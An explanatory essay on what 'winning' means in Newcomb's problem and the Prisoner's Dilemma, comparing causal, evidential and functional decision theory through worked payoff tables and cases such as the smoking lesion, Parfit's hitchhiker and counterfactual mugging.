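# What Counts as Winning in Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

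## What are the two problems, and what could winning mean in them?

Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are puzzles that each give a person two options and a small table of payoffs. Careful people have disagreed about both for more than half a century. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use them to test decision procedures, which are rules, theories or programs that take a described situation and return a choice. They usually do this by asking which procedure wins. Unlike the rules of chess, however, the puzzles don't define a win, so two people who agree on every payoff can still disagree about who won.

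### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the first problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969.

You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has been right 90% of the time. She has now gone, and you know all of this. Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) chose the 90% figure in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* so that they could calculate with it.

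| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the predictor predicted. But the predictor's record makes the top-left and bottom-right cells much more likely than the other two, and in those cells one-boxing pays $1,000,000 while two-boxing pays $1,000.

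Nozick remarked that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", each half thinking the other silly, but most of the readers' letters he counted favoured one box. Gardner printed Nozick's report on the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the writers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both, while most of the rest thought the set-up impossible and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers leaned towards two boxes in a 2020 survey cited in the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing two boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

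### Two calculations

Both camps can claim to maximise expected value. To find the expected value of an act, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The camps disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your choosing it. Your choice is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, so you use the probability of each prediction given that choice:

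One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, which has a much higher expected value. This would hold even if the predictor were far less reliable. If M is the million, K is the thousand, and q is her reliability, assumed to be the same for both kinds of chooser, then one-boxing is worth qM and two-boxing is worth (1 − q)(M + K) + qK, which simplifies to M + K − qM. The two are equal when q = (M + K)/2M, or 0.5005. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the same threshold in another form, where q can be the average of her reliability with one-boxers and her reliability with two-boxers. If value is proportional to money, the theories therefore disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. The threshold is higher if a second half-million matters less to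 you than the first.

The 90% in the sums above is the chance that she foresaw your choice, given what you chose. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out, as Schmidtz and Wright note, that "right 90% of the time" could equally mean the chance that people do what she forecast, given the forecast. These two chances can differ greatly. Suppose she expects one-boxing from 100 people and is right about 90 of them, and expects two-boxing from 900 people and is right about 810. Both kinds of forecast are right 90% of the time, but 180 people take one box and only half of them find the million.

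Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing you do now can reach back and alter the contents of the box. Let p be the probability that the million is there, whatever your reasons for settling on that figure. Since your act does not affect p, the same p goes into both lines:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

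The expected payoff from two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than from one-boxing for every value of p. When p is one half, the expected payoffs are $501,000 and $500,000. A two-boxer who knows herself well may put p close to zero and expect to go home with $1,000. She still takes both boxes because she thinks she would otherwise go home with nothing. Nozick thought many of the letter writers had missed this and assumed that two-boxers hoped to outwit the predictor.

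William Bamberger, an economist whose letter appears in Gardner, tried to explain where one-boxers go wrong. He wrote that they compare the average takings of people who choose one box with the average takings of people who choose two, rather than computing what a given person would get from each choice. That is a fair description of the EDT calculation, but Nozick replied that it doesn't settle the disputed question of which probabilities a given person should use for her own case.

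### When dominance can be trusted

The table alone cannot settle the matter, because its columns can be relabelled. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it using the same facts, but with the headings "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 and $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, and neither row dominates.

Dominance reasoning fails in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. A natural repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the columns are the same whichever act you choose. In Newcomb's problem they differ, so the repair favours taking one box.

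Nozick considered this repair and gave it up. He imagined a man who knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers to scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but he considers becoming a baseball player instead because athletes are less likely to carry the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career is evidence about who his father was but cannot change it. He concluded that dominance depends on whether the act influences the state, and that mere correlation is not enough. CDT turns this idea into a rule. Nozick also warned that an easy case cannot settle a similar hard one, since whatever makes the second case hard may also change the right answer. The father case is good evidence that correlation does not always matter, but weaker evidence that a prediction of your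 own choice is the same sort of thing as a gene.

A newer theory denies that the forecast and the gene are the same sort of thing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Two calculators give the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor runs something like your decision procedure in her head. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should therefore choose as if you were setting the output of your procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An FDT agent takes one box because she counts the forecast among the things that would differ if her procedure had a different output. She treats a gene as a causal decision theorist would, because a gene doesn't run a copy of anyone's reasoning. The paper admits that the theory is incomplete. Applying it requires working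 out what would follow if a fixed function returned something other than what it does return, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that.

All three theories can score either an act or a policy, which is a full plan for what to do in each situation you might meet. In the standard Newcomb's problem, you learn nothing before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. If the opaque box were glass instead, the two would differ, because a policy would have to say what to do if you see the box is full and what to do if you see it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of their theory in which you choose among policies.

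### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Neither prisoner cares much what happens to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

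Staying silent counts as cooperating with your partner, and confessing as defecting. With points in place of prison terms, where more is better, New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the customary numbers:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Each payoff has a letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 for defecting alone. R, the reward, is the 3 for joint cooperation. P, the punishment, is the 1 for joint defection, and S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 for cooperating alone. A single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as T > R > P > S. Repeated play usually adds the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. These payoffs meet it, since 2R is 6 and T + S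 is 5.

The same dominance argument applies here. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting also has the higher causal expected value. If the other player cooperates with probability p whatever you do, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, which is larger for every p. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and score 1, when both could have scored 3. Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the one outcome from which neither player gains by changing moves alone.

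This can happen even if neither player makes an arithmetical mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether the argument for defecting still holds when the two players think alike, much as they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

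### The appeal to winning

Philosophers had long asked which choice in these puzzles was rational. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote the FDT paper with Soares, proposed a blunter test: "Rational agents should WIN." Winning in his sense need not be selfish, since an agent who cares about other people wins by making them happy. He argued that a theorist should look at who leaves with the most money, work out what sort of agent that is, and base the notion of reasonableness on the answer, rather than start with an idea of the reasonable choice and make excuses when reasonable people leave with $1,000. He also warned against "defining the 'winner'" as somebody other than the person on top of the heap of money. He granted that none of this was a knockdown case against CDT.

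Yudkowsky and Soares measure winning by what they call utility achieved, the average utility an agent would get by facing the same dilemma repeatedly. One-boxers score higher on this measure in Newcomb's problem, which matches the old complaint that two-boxers end up poor.

The meaning of "winning" can change from one puzzle to another. In Newcomb's problem, the winner is the person who walks away richer. But in counterfactual mugging, many of those who talk of winning count a person as the winner even though she hands over $100 and gets nothing back, because her willingness to pay would have earned her far more had a coin fallen the other way. A newcomer could reasonably suspect circular reasoning, in which a theory decides what counts as winning in each puzzle and is then defended by counting its wins. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) makes the related argument that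 "winning" offers very little guidance without further substantive assumptions, because on its own it lets a very wide range of decisions pass as rational.

Setting the standard before judging the theories avoids this circularity. Such a standard, called a win condition, specifies what earns the score, for whom, from when and compared with what. Writing one down requires five choices, and most claims about winning leave some of them unstated.

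- Whose payoff counts: in the Prisoner's Dilemma a lone defector gets the highest score open to one player, 5, while joint cooperation gives the pair its highest total, 6.
- Which unit earns the score: it may be the act, the policy or the standing disposition behind them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a causal decision theorist can approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box while calling the act of one-boxing irrational.
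- From what moment the scoring runs: before the predictor makes her forecast, a binding promise to take one box raises the chance of the million, and after the forecast it raises nothing.
- Against which comparison: a person's takings can stand beside those of people who chose differently, or beside what she herself would have had, which *Two-boxing is irrational* identifies as the two-boxer's only possible aim, "getting more than I would if I were to one-box".
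- Over which problems or opponents: a rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet does badly almost everywhere, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it triumphs where a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it.

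## Does ending up richer show that the choice was better?

The best-known argument for taking one box compares what people take home. One-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so the one-boxer asks, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned this taunt into a formal argument in 2012, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates it in four steps:

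1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box, whatever CDT recommends. With the 90% predictor, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Defenders of two-boxing accept these figures but deny that the higher average shows that taking one box is the better choice.

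It would be circular to defend that step by adding the premise that rational people maximise expected return. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the "expected return" in these sums is the expected value that EDT computes, so the premise assumes EDT. He thinks one-boxers should instead argue that the best explanation for why they are richer on average is that they choose more rationally, which leaves two-boxers needing a better explanation.

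### The two-boxer's explanation

Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A typical two-boxer faced $1,000 and an empty box, so she took all the money there was and never had a chance at the million. A typical one-boxer faced $1,001,000 and left $1,000 behind. Lewis took his conclusion from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards people for the irrational choices she predicts, irrational people will get rich.

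Wells illustrates this with a game in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes. Blue-eyed players tend to take one box, and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer because of their eye colour, but they would all have done better to take both boxes. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells thinks this feature explains the gap in wealth just as eye colour did.

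The two games differ in one way that matters to evidentialists (followers of EDT). Players who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from their choice, so an evidentialist would take both. In Newcomb's problem, nobody knows what the scan found, so a player's choice is still evidence about it.

Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could make rational people poor, and he concluded that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for exactly those people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same goes for two-boxing. If the two choices tie, he never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they don't tie. Every version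 of the story is contradictory. An evidentialist can therefore go on believing that no predictor can reserve the riches for irrational people if the players know what he is doing. A causalist, who follows CDT, can go on believing that Newcomb's predictor does exactly that, so Lewis called the debate a standoff.

### Who may be compared with whom

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe borrows an argument from Gibbard and Harper about a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Their friend Fred saw a million in his left box and took only that box. Erica and Chloe both saw an empty left box. Both women think Fred was wrong to leave $1,000 that he could see and could have taken. Yet Fred went home richer than Erica. Chloe argues that if Erica's riches show that she is rational,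 Fred's should show that he is too.

Erica answers that she and Fred weren't making the same choice. Two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred had seen a million dollars in his box while she had seen that hers was empty. Ahmed agrees. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. In the ordinary version, everyone has the same evidence, and one-boxers end up richer.

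Her answer is consistent, but the dispute is now about how to sort people into groups. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Ahmed's defence of the argument in a blog post, *Why ain'cha rich?*, which has the same title as Lewis's paper. He would sort people by the facts outside their control, including what is in the box, so a person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 faces a different choice from a person choosing between nothing and $1,000. Defenders of FDT sort more coarsely than either she or Schwarz does, and treat a player who sees a full box and a player who sees an empty one as facing the same problem.

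| People face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| their evidence when they choose | One-boxers are richer | Two-boxers are richer by $1,000 |
| all relevant facts outside their control | Two-boxers are richer by $1,000 | Two-boxers are richer by $1,000 |
| only the rules of the game | One-boxers are richer | One-boxers are richer |

Schwarz admits he cannot justify his way of sorting people without assuming CDT. He thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT are in the same position, and concludes that the argument from riches always begs the question between rival decision rules.

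Ending up richer can still be good evidence of a better choice when every way of sorting people favours the same option. In an example from Wells, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and you may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it free gain $1,000 on average and people who pay lose $2,000, so those who pay clearly chose badly.

### Comparing people in the same long run

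Erica's averages describe what would happen if people made the same choice many times. Chloe objects that a one-boxer and a two-boxer would not meet the same boxes over such a long run. She wants to know how each option would do in the long run that a given chooser can expect. Gallow gives her a formula for this:

CER(A | B) = the sum, over every state K, of Pr(K | B) × V(A in K)

Here K is a way things might stand outside your control, such as the million being in the box. Pr(K | B) is the probability of K given that you choose B, and V(A in K) is what option A pays in that state. So CER(A | B) is the average return of A in the long run faced by people who choose B. A two-boxer finds the million 10% of the time and a one-boxer finds it 90% of the time, which gives four figures:

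| | In the two-boxer's long run | In the one-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| Taking both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 |
| Taking one box | $100,000 | $900,000 |

Erica and Chloe accept all four figures. Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000, because those are the sums one-boxers and two-boxers actually take home. Chloe compares the figures within a column, where taking two boxes always earns $1,000 more. She proposes that a choice is irrational if the people who make it would earn more in the long run by choosing the alternative.

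Chloe's rule breaks down in another game, where a predictor leaves $100 behind one of two doors, black or white, choosing the one she expects you not to open. The predictor is right 80% of the time. People who open the black door average $20, but they would have averaged $80 if they had opened the white door on the same plays. The reverse is true for people who open the white door. So Chloe's rule makes opening either door irrational, even though there are no other options.

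Chloe tries to repair the rule by judging strategies that open each door with some probability, but this forces her to pretend that the predictor can't foresee her picks. Erica uses a game with two envelopes to show that this pretence loses Chloe money. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if she expected you to take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time. The repaired rule has Chloe take X seven times out of eight, so she would average $11.25. Erica would collect $20 by taking Y every time, and Chloe could do the same.

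Chloe then gives up looking for one long run that is fair to both of them. Instead, she measures how much wealth a choice creates, which is the difference between what it earns and what the alternative would have earned in the same long run:

wealth created by A = CER(A | A) − CER(the alternative | A)

Two-boxing creates $1,000, while one-boxing destroys $1,000. Choosing either door destroys $60, so the loss is unavoidable and either choice is permissible. Chloe compares the one-boxer to an heir, whose large fortune does not show that he invests well if most of it was a gift. The one-boxer's million was also a gift, from the predictor.

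Erica asks why she can't just count how much her fortune grew. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor pays the million, if there is one, into your bank account the day before you decide whether to take the $1,000. Erica would still leave the $1,000, but her fortune would not grow at all when she chose. Since the two versions are alike in every way that matters, Chloe thinks it is wrong to measure how much a fortune grows.

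Chloe's measure gives causalists a link between money and rationality, but it can favor a choice that predictably earns less. In the envelope game, taking X destroys $10 and taking Y destroys $70, so by her rule she should take X. She will then average $10 while Erica collects $20 every time, and she knows this in advance. Chloe accepts the result and says that people can end up poor because they are rational. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt her rule that doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. Erica finally argues that leaving the thousand is evidence of the million, and that this is enough to give her credit for it. Chloe says that this raises many further problems and leaves them for another time, so they part without agreeing.

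### Games in which evidentialists end up poorer

Causalists can also use the taunt against evidentialists. Schwarz describes a bet invented by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, the bettor hears from a perfect predictor whether her bet will win. An evidentialist who hears that she will win backs the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still backs the Red Sox, because she would rather lose $1 than $2. She loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist, who backs the Yankees, gains an average of 70 cents.

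Ahmed replies that the evidentialist's option isn't foreseeably worse given what she knows when she bets. People who back the Red Sox collect more than other bettors who are told they will win, and lose less than other bettors who are told they will lose. They are poorer overall only because they are told far more often that they will lose.

Wells wanted a game that gives everyone the same opportunities, so he started from the box with the cheque or the bill, whose contents depend only on a fair coin. He added a predictor who forecasts whether you will pay $3,000 for the box or take it free, and who controls a light. If the box holds the cheque and she expects you to take it free, she turns the light on. If it holds the bill and she expects you to pay, she turns the light off. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to decide. You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without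 looking.

Paying for the box wastes $3,000 whatever is inside. But suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If you pay, she must have expected you to pay, and for such people the light is on only when the box holds the cheque. If you take the box free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill. The average takings, before any fee for not looking, work out as follows:

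| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take the box free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Whether the light is on or off, people who pay for the box do better than people who take it free. But they do much worse overall, because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box free see it on three quarters of the time. An evidentialist who looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this, and before looking she would much rather not pay for the box. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box free anyway, and gains $1,000 a game.

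One defence of the evidentialist is that she would do as well as the causalist if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either but still does better.

Ahmed objected in 2020 that the two players have different evidence at the start, since each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson replies that this objection would also defeat the original argument, because an evidentialist facing Newcomb's problem expects a full box and a causalist expects an empty one. An evidentialist might answer that this difference comes from the choice being judged in Newcomb's problem, but from a later choice in Wells's game. That may save the original argument, but it does not explain why she should be content with her theory when she would pay $2,000 to avoid following it in the light.

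Weatherson designed a game that avoids Ahmed's objection. You see how a fair coin has landed and then announce Up or Down. A demon, who has already predicted what you would announce for each side of the coin, uses your announcement to guess how it landed. After heads, Up pays 40 if he guesses right and 400 if he guesses wrong, while Down pays nothing, so everybody says Up. After tails, an evidentialist says Down, because people who say Down then collect 44 and people who say Up average 34. But this plan reveals the coin's result to the demon, so he guesses right after heads as well. The evidentialist therefore gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A follower of Gallow's causal theory says Up either way, so the announcement doesn't help the demon, and she averages 127.

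Weatherson does not claim that this makes Gallow's theory better. If the 400 payoff were below 60, the evidentialist would come out ahead. But that payoff has no bearing on what to do after tails, the only point where the two players disagree. He concludes that the argument from riches shows which theory would have been more profitable to adopt beforehand. EDT judges an act by what you can expect once you face the choice, so he thinks its defenders cannot consistently use the argument. Someone who judges dispositions rather than acts may still be able to use it.

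Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Ahmed about Wells's game and offer a case with no outside predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they show him one light in each of two rounds, green for heads and red for tails, and each light matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, and he is certain he would decide the same way each time he saw red. A second coin toss determines which light is bright and which is dim. John now sees a dim red light.

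Paying can't change how the coin landed, and under both CDT and FDT he should keep his dollar. Under EDT he should pay, because the probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. If 2,000 prisoners never pay and another 2,000 always pay when they see red, the captors torture 1,000 in each group. Among those who never pay, 1,000 see a dim red light at some point, and 900 of them will be tortured. Among those who pay, 1,090 see one, and 945 of them will be tortured. Paying saves nobody and only causes more people to see the red light, including some who will go free.

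One light is bright and the other dim so that John can't have the same experience twice. If he could, someone might object that, on one minority view about how to reason when you don't know what time it is, paying would make no difference to the probability. With the difference in brightness, the standard views all give the figures above.

Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from riches counts against EDT here, since payers are tortured just as often as non-payers and end up poorer. A stubborn evidentialist could reply that John should compare himself only with people who have his evidence, and that among prisoners who see a dim red light, payers do fare better. The reply is right about the numbers, but the rule of comparing only people with the same evidence looks much worse here than it did with the transparent boxes, because a prisoner can improve his group's average just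 by paying to bring luckier people into it.

### The smoking lesion

A well-known medical example shows that a group's average outcome can be a poor guide to whether its members chose well. Susan would like to smoke. In her world smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) reports that practically everyone agrees she should smoke. Non-smokers live longer on average, but only because fewer of them have the lesion. Neal imagines a non-smoker asking a smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can reply that she has the lesion through no fault of her own.

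EDT at first seems to recommend that Susan not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, Susan can notice that desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Once she has noticed it, she already has the evidence about the lesion and smoking adds none, so EDT permits her to smoke.

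The defence works as long as the lesion acts through something Susan can feel. But it may also undermine the evidential case for one-boxing. If Newcomb's predictor works by detecting an inclination you can feel, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction, and under EDT you should take both boxes. Eells accepted this and argued that a rational evidentialist would two-box.

Neal changes the example so that there is no tickle. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. People with the lesion tend to reason like causalists and smoke, while people without it tend to reason like evidentialists and abstain. Eells had ruled this out because he thought rational people would all follow the same rule. Neal replies that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows how often careful people get decision theory wrong. He thinks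 Susan should still smoke, but admits that this is an intuitive judgement and that an evidentialist might disagree.

### A predictor who could exist

Neal tries to extend that judgement to Newcomb's problem by describing a predictor who could exist today. The predictor sorts people into categories, using facts such as height, education and brain volume, and finds out how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples she uses only two categories and is right 77% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box. But EDT favours one box only if the person choosing doesn't know too much about her method. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor expects philosophy students to take both boxes can work out that the opaque box is empty, and then even EDT favours taking both.

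Neal also describes a simpler, impersonal game. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box. You know that 80% of people choose the same way, but you don't know which way. If you consider yourself typical, your own choice is an 80% reliable sign of what the majority does, so under EDT you should take one box. But if anyone gets the million, everyone does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that the argument from riches has no force in this game.

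The answer depends on whether you look at one population or several. Imagine two towns of equal size. In the first, 80% of people take one box, and everyone's opaque box contains $1 million. In the second, 80% take both, and everyone's opaque box is empty. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, but within each town the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. The combined averages differ mainly because most one-boxers live in the richer town, and taking only one box doesn't move anyone there.

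Neal thinks an ordinary Newcomb problem with a statistical predictor differs from this only in being more complicated. Upbringing, reading, genes and much else affect both your choice and the choices of the people the predictor studied. If you knew exactly how these influences worked, you would take both boxes. Neal argues that because this is true however they work, you should take both boxes even without knowing. Ahmed rejects this last step. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box before you learn the details but not afterwards, so he sees nothing odd in choosing differently once you know them. Neal's examples make two-boxing look sensible, but they don't refute someone who thinks such signs matter in themselves.

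Neal reaches a different answer for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He argues that she could be that accurate only by simulating each person's thoughts in detail, which nobody can do at present. If a mind depends on how a system functions, not what it is made of, then the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. So you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. If you are, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and under CDT you should take one box.

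For this to work, the simulated person has to care about the money that the real one will receive. If she does, and the simulation is exact, a causalist should take one box even if the chance of being the simulation is only about one in a thousand, because one-boxing gains a million if you are the simulation and costs a thousand if you aren't. If the predictor runs several less reliable simulations, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best. A causalist therefore needs to know how the predictor makes her forecasts, as well as that 90% of them are right.

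## Is the act scored or the policy, and from what moment?

Before the predictor makes the forecast, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all agree that it is best to be a one-boxer. The follower of CDT agrees because anything she does then to fix her later choice will also help to cause the forecast. One-boxers take home $799,000 more on average than two-boxers, so she would pay up to that amount for a contract that forced her to take one box. After the forecast, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the contract. Followers of the three theories disagree about whether the earlier or the later valuation should govern the choice.

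Yudkowsky and Soares use such contracts to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A causalist would bind herself in advance to take one box, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because not smoking wouldn't prevent the cancer. They conclude that a forecast differs from a lesion in a way that matters to the decision. A causalist can agree and reply that the difference disappears once the forecast has been made.

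### Winning agents and winning decisions

*Why one-box?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an undecided reader, is an imaginary dialogue with a one-boxer. The one-boxer argues that rationality is about winning and that two-boxers don't win. The reader replies that a two-boxer can accept almost all of this. She agrees that winning means ending up with the most utility, and that a one-boxer is the best type of person to be. But she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. In her view, the million came from the type of person you were when the predictor studied you, and your decision only settles whether you also get the $1,000. She therefore thinks taking both boxes is the winning decision, even though the winning agent takes one. The reader suggests that this mismatch is all she means when she calls the problem unfair.

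One commenter replied by raising the stakes. Suppose if the predictor expects you to take one box, she spares your daughter's life instead of giving you a million. The commenter thought that a two-boxer who keeps to her distinction is letting her daughter die over a fine point. The reader answered that the daughter would die because of what her parent was like when the forecast was made, which the parent can no longer change. Higher stakes make two-boxing feel worse, but they don't change the structure of the argument, since a causalist would already have given almost anything for the contract.

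Another objection was that two-boxers treat decisions as if they had no causes, so that a person could choose something that conflicts with her own type. The reader denied this. You work out what an act causes by imagining a change to the act and to nothing before it, and you can do that without believing that acts have no causes.

Two-boxers think that a person standing in front of the boxes should take both, and one-boxers think that she should take only one. Because they disagree about what she should do, the two camps are not simply answering different questions, one about agents and the other about decisions.

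A person with the character of a one-boxer who, by some fluke, takes both boxes will earn the maximum of $1,001,000 if the predictor judges people by their general character. If she forecasts the choice itself, however it comes about, she will usually have foreseen the fluke and left the opaque box empty.

### Three cases with something to see first

Scoring acts and scoring policies can give different verdicts when you see something before you choose, as you do in three well-known cases.

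In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are made of glass. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects that, on seeing both boxes full, you would leave the $1,000 behind. Now you see both boxes full. If you take both, you get $1,001,000, and if you take one, you get $1,000,000. Beforehand, the figures look very different. A person whose policy is to leave the $1,000 will find the million nine times in ten. The tenth time she finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000:

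0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

A person who takes both boxes whatever she sees has a 10% chance of getting $1,001,000 and a 90% chance of getting $1,000, for an expected payoff of only $101,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares put the loss from dying at $1,000,000. A hitchhiker who will pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other, an average loss of $10,990. One who won't pay dies in 99 cases out of 100, an average loss of $990,000. These averages depend on the hitchhiker knowing what she will do, because someone who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get her lift and keep her money.

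In counterfactual mugging, a predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks you for $100. On heads, she gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but once the coin has landed tails and she asks for the money, paying only costs you $100.

| | Value beforehand of giving up the money | Value beforehand of keeping it | Cost of giving it up now |
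|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | $900,100 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $0 | $100 |

A causalist keeps the money in all three cases, because giving it up has no good effects. An evidentialist also keeps it. She takes one box when the second box is opaque, because her choice is evidence about contents she can't see, but in these cases she can already see the million, the city, or the coin. An updateless agent gives up the money in all three, because she judges policies by their expected value before any observation and then keeps to the best one.

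Counterfactual mugging is the hardest of the three cases to accept. The person who leaves $1,000 in the glass box gets a million, and the hitchhiker who pays survives. But the person who hands over $100 gets nothing in return, because the policy of paying benefits only people whose coin landed the other way.

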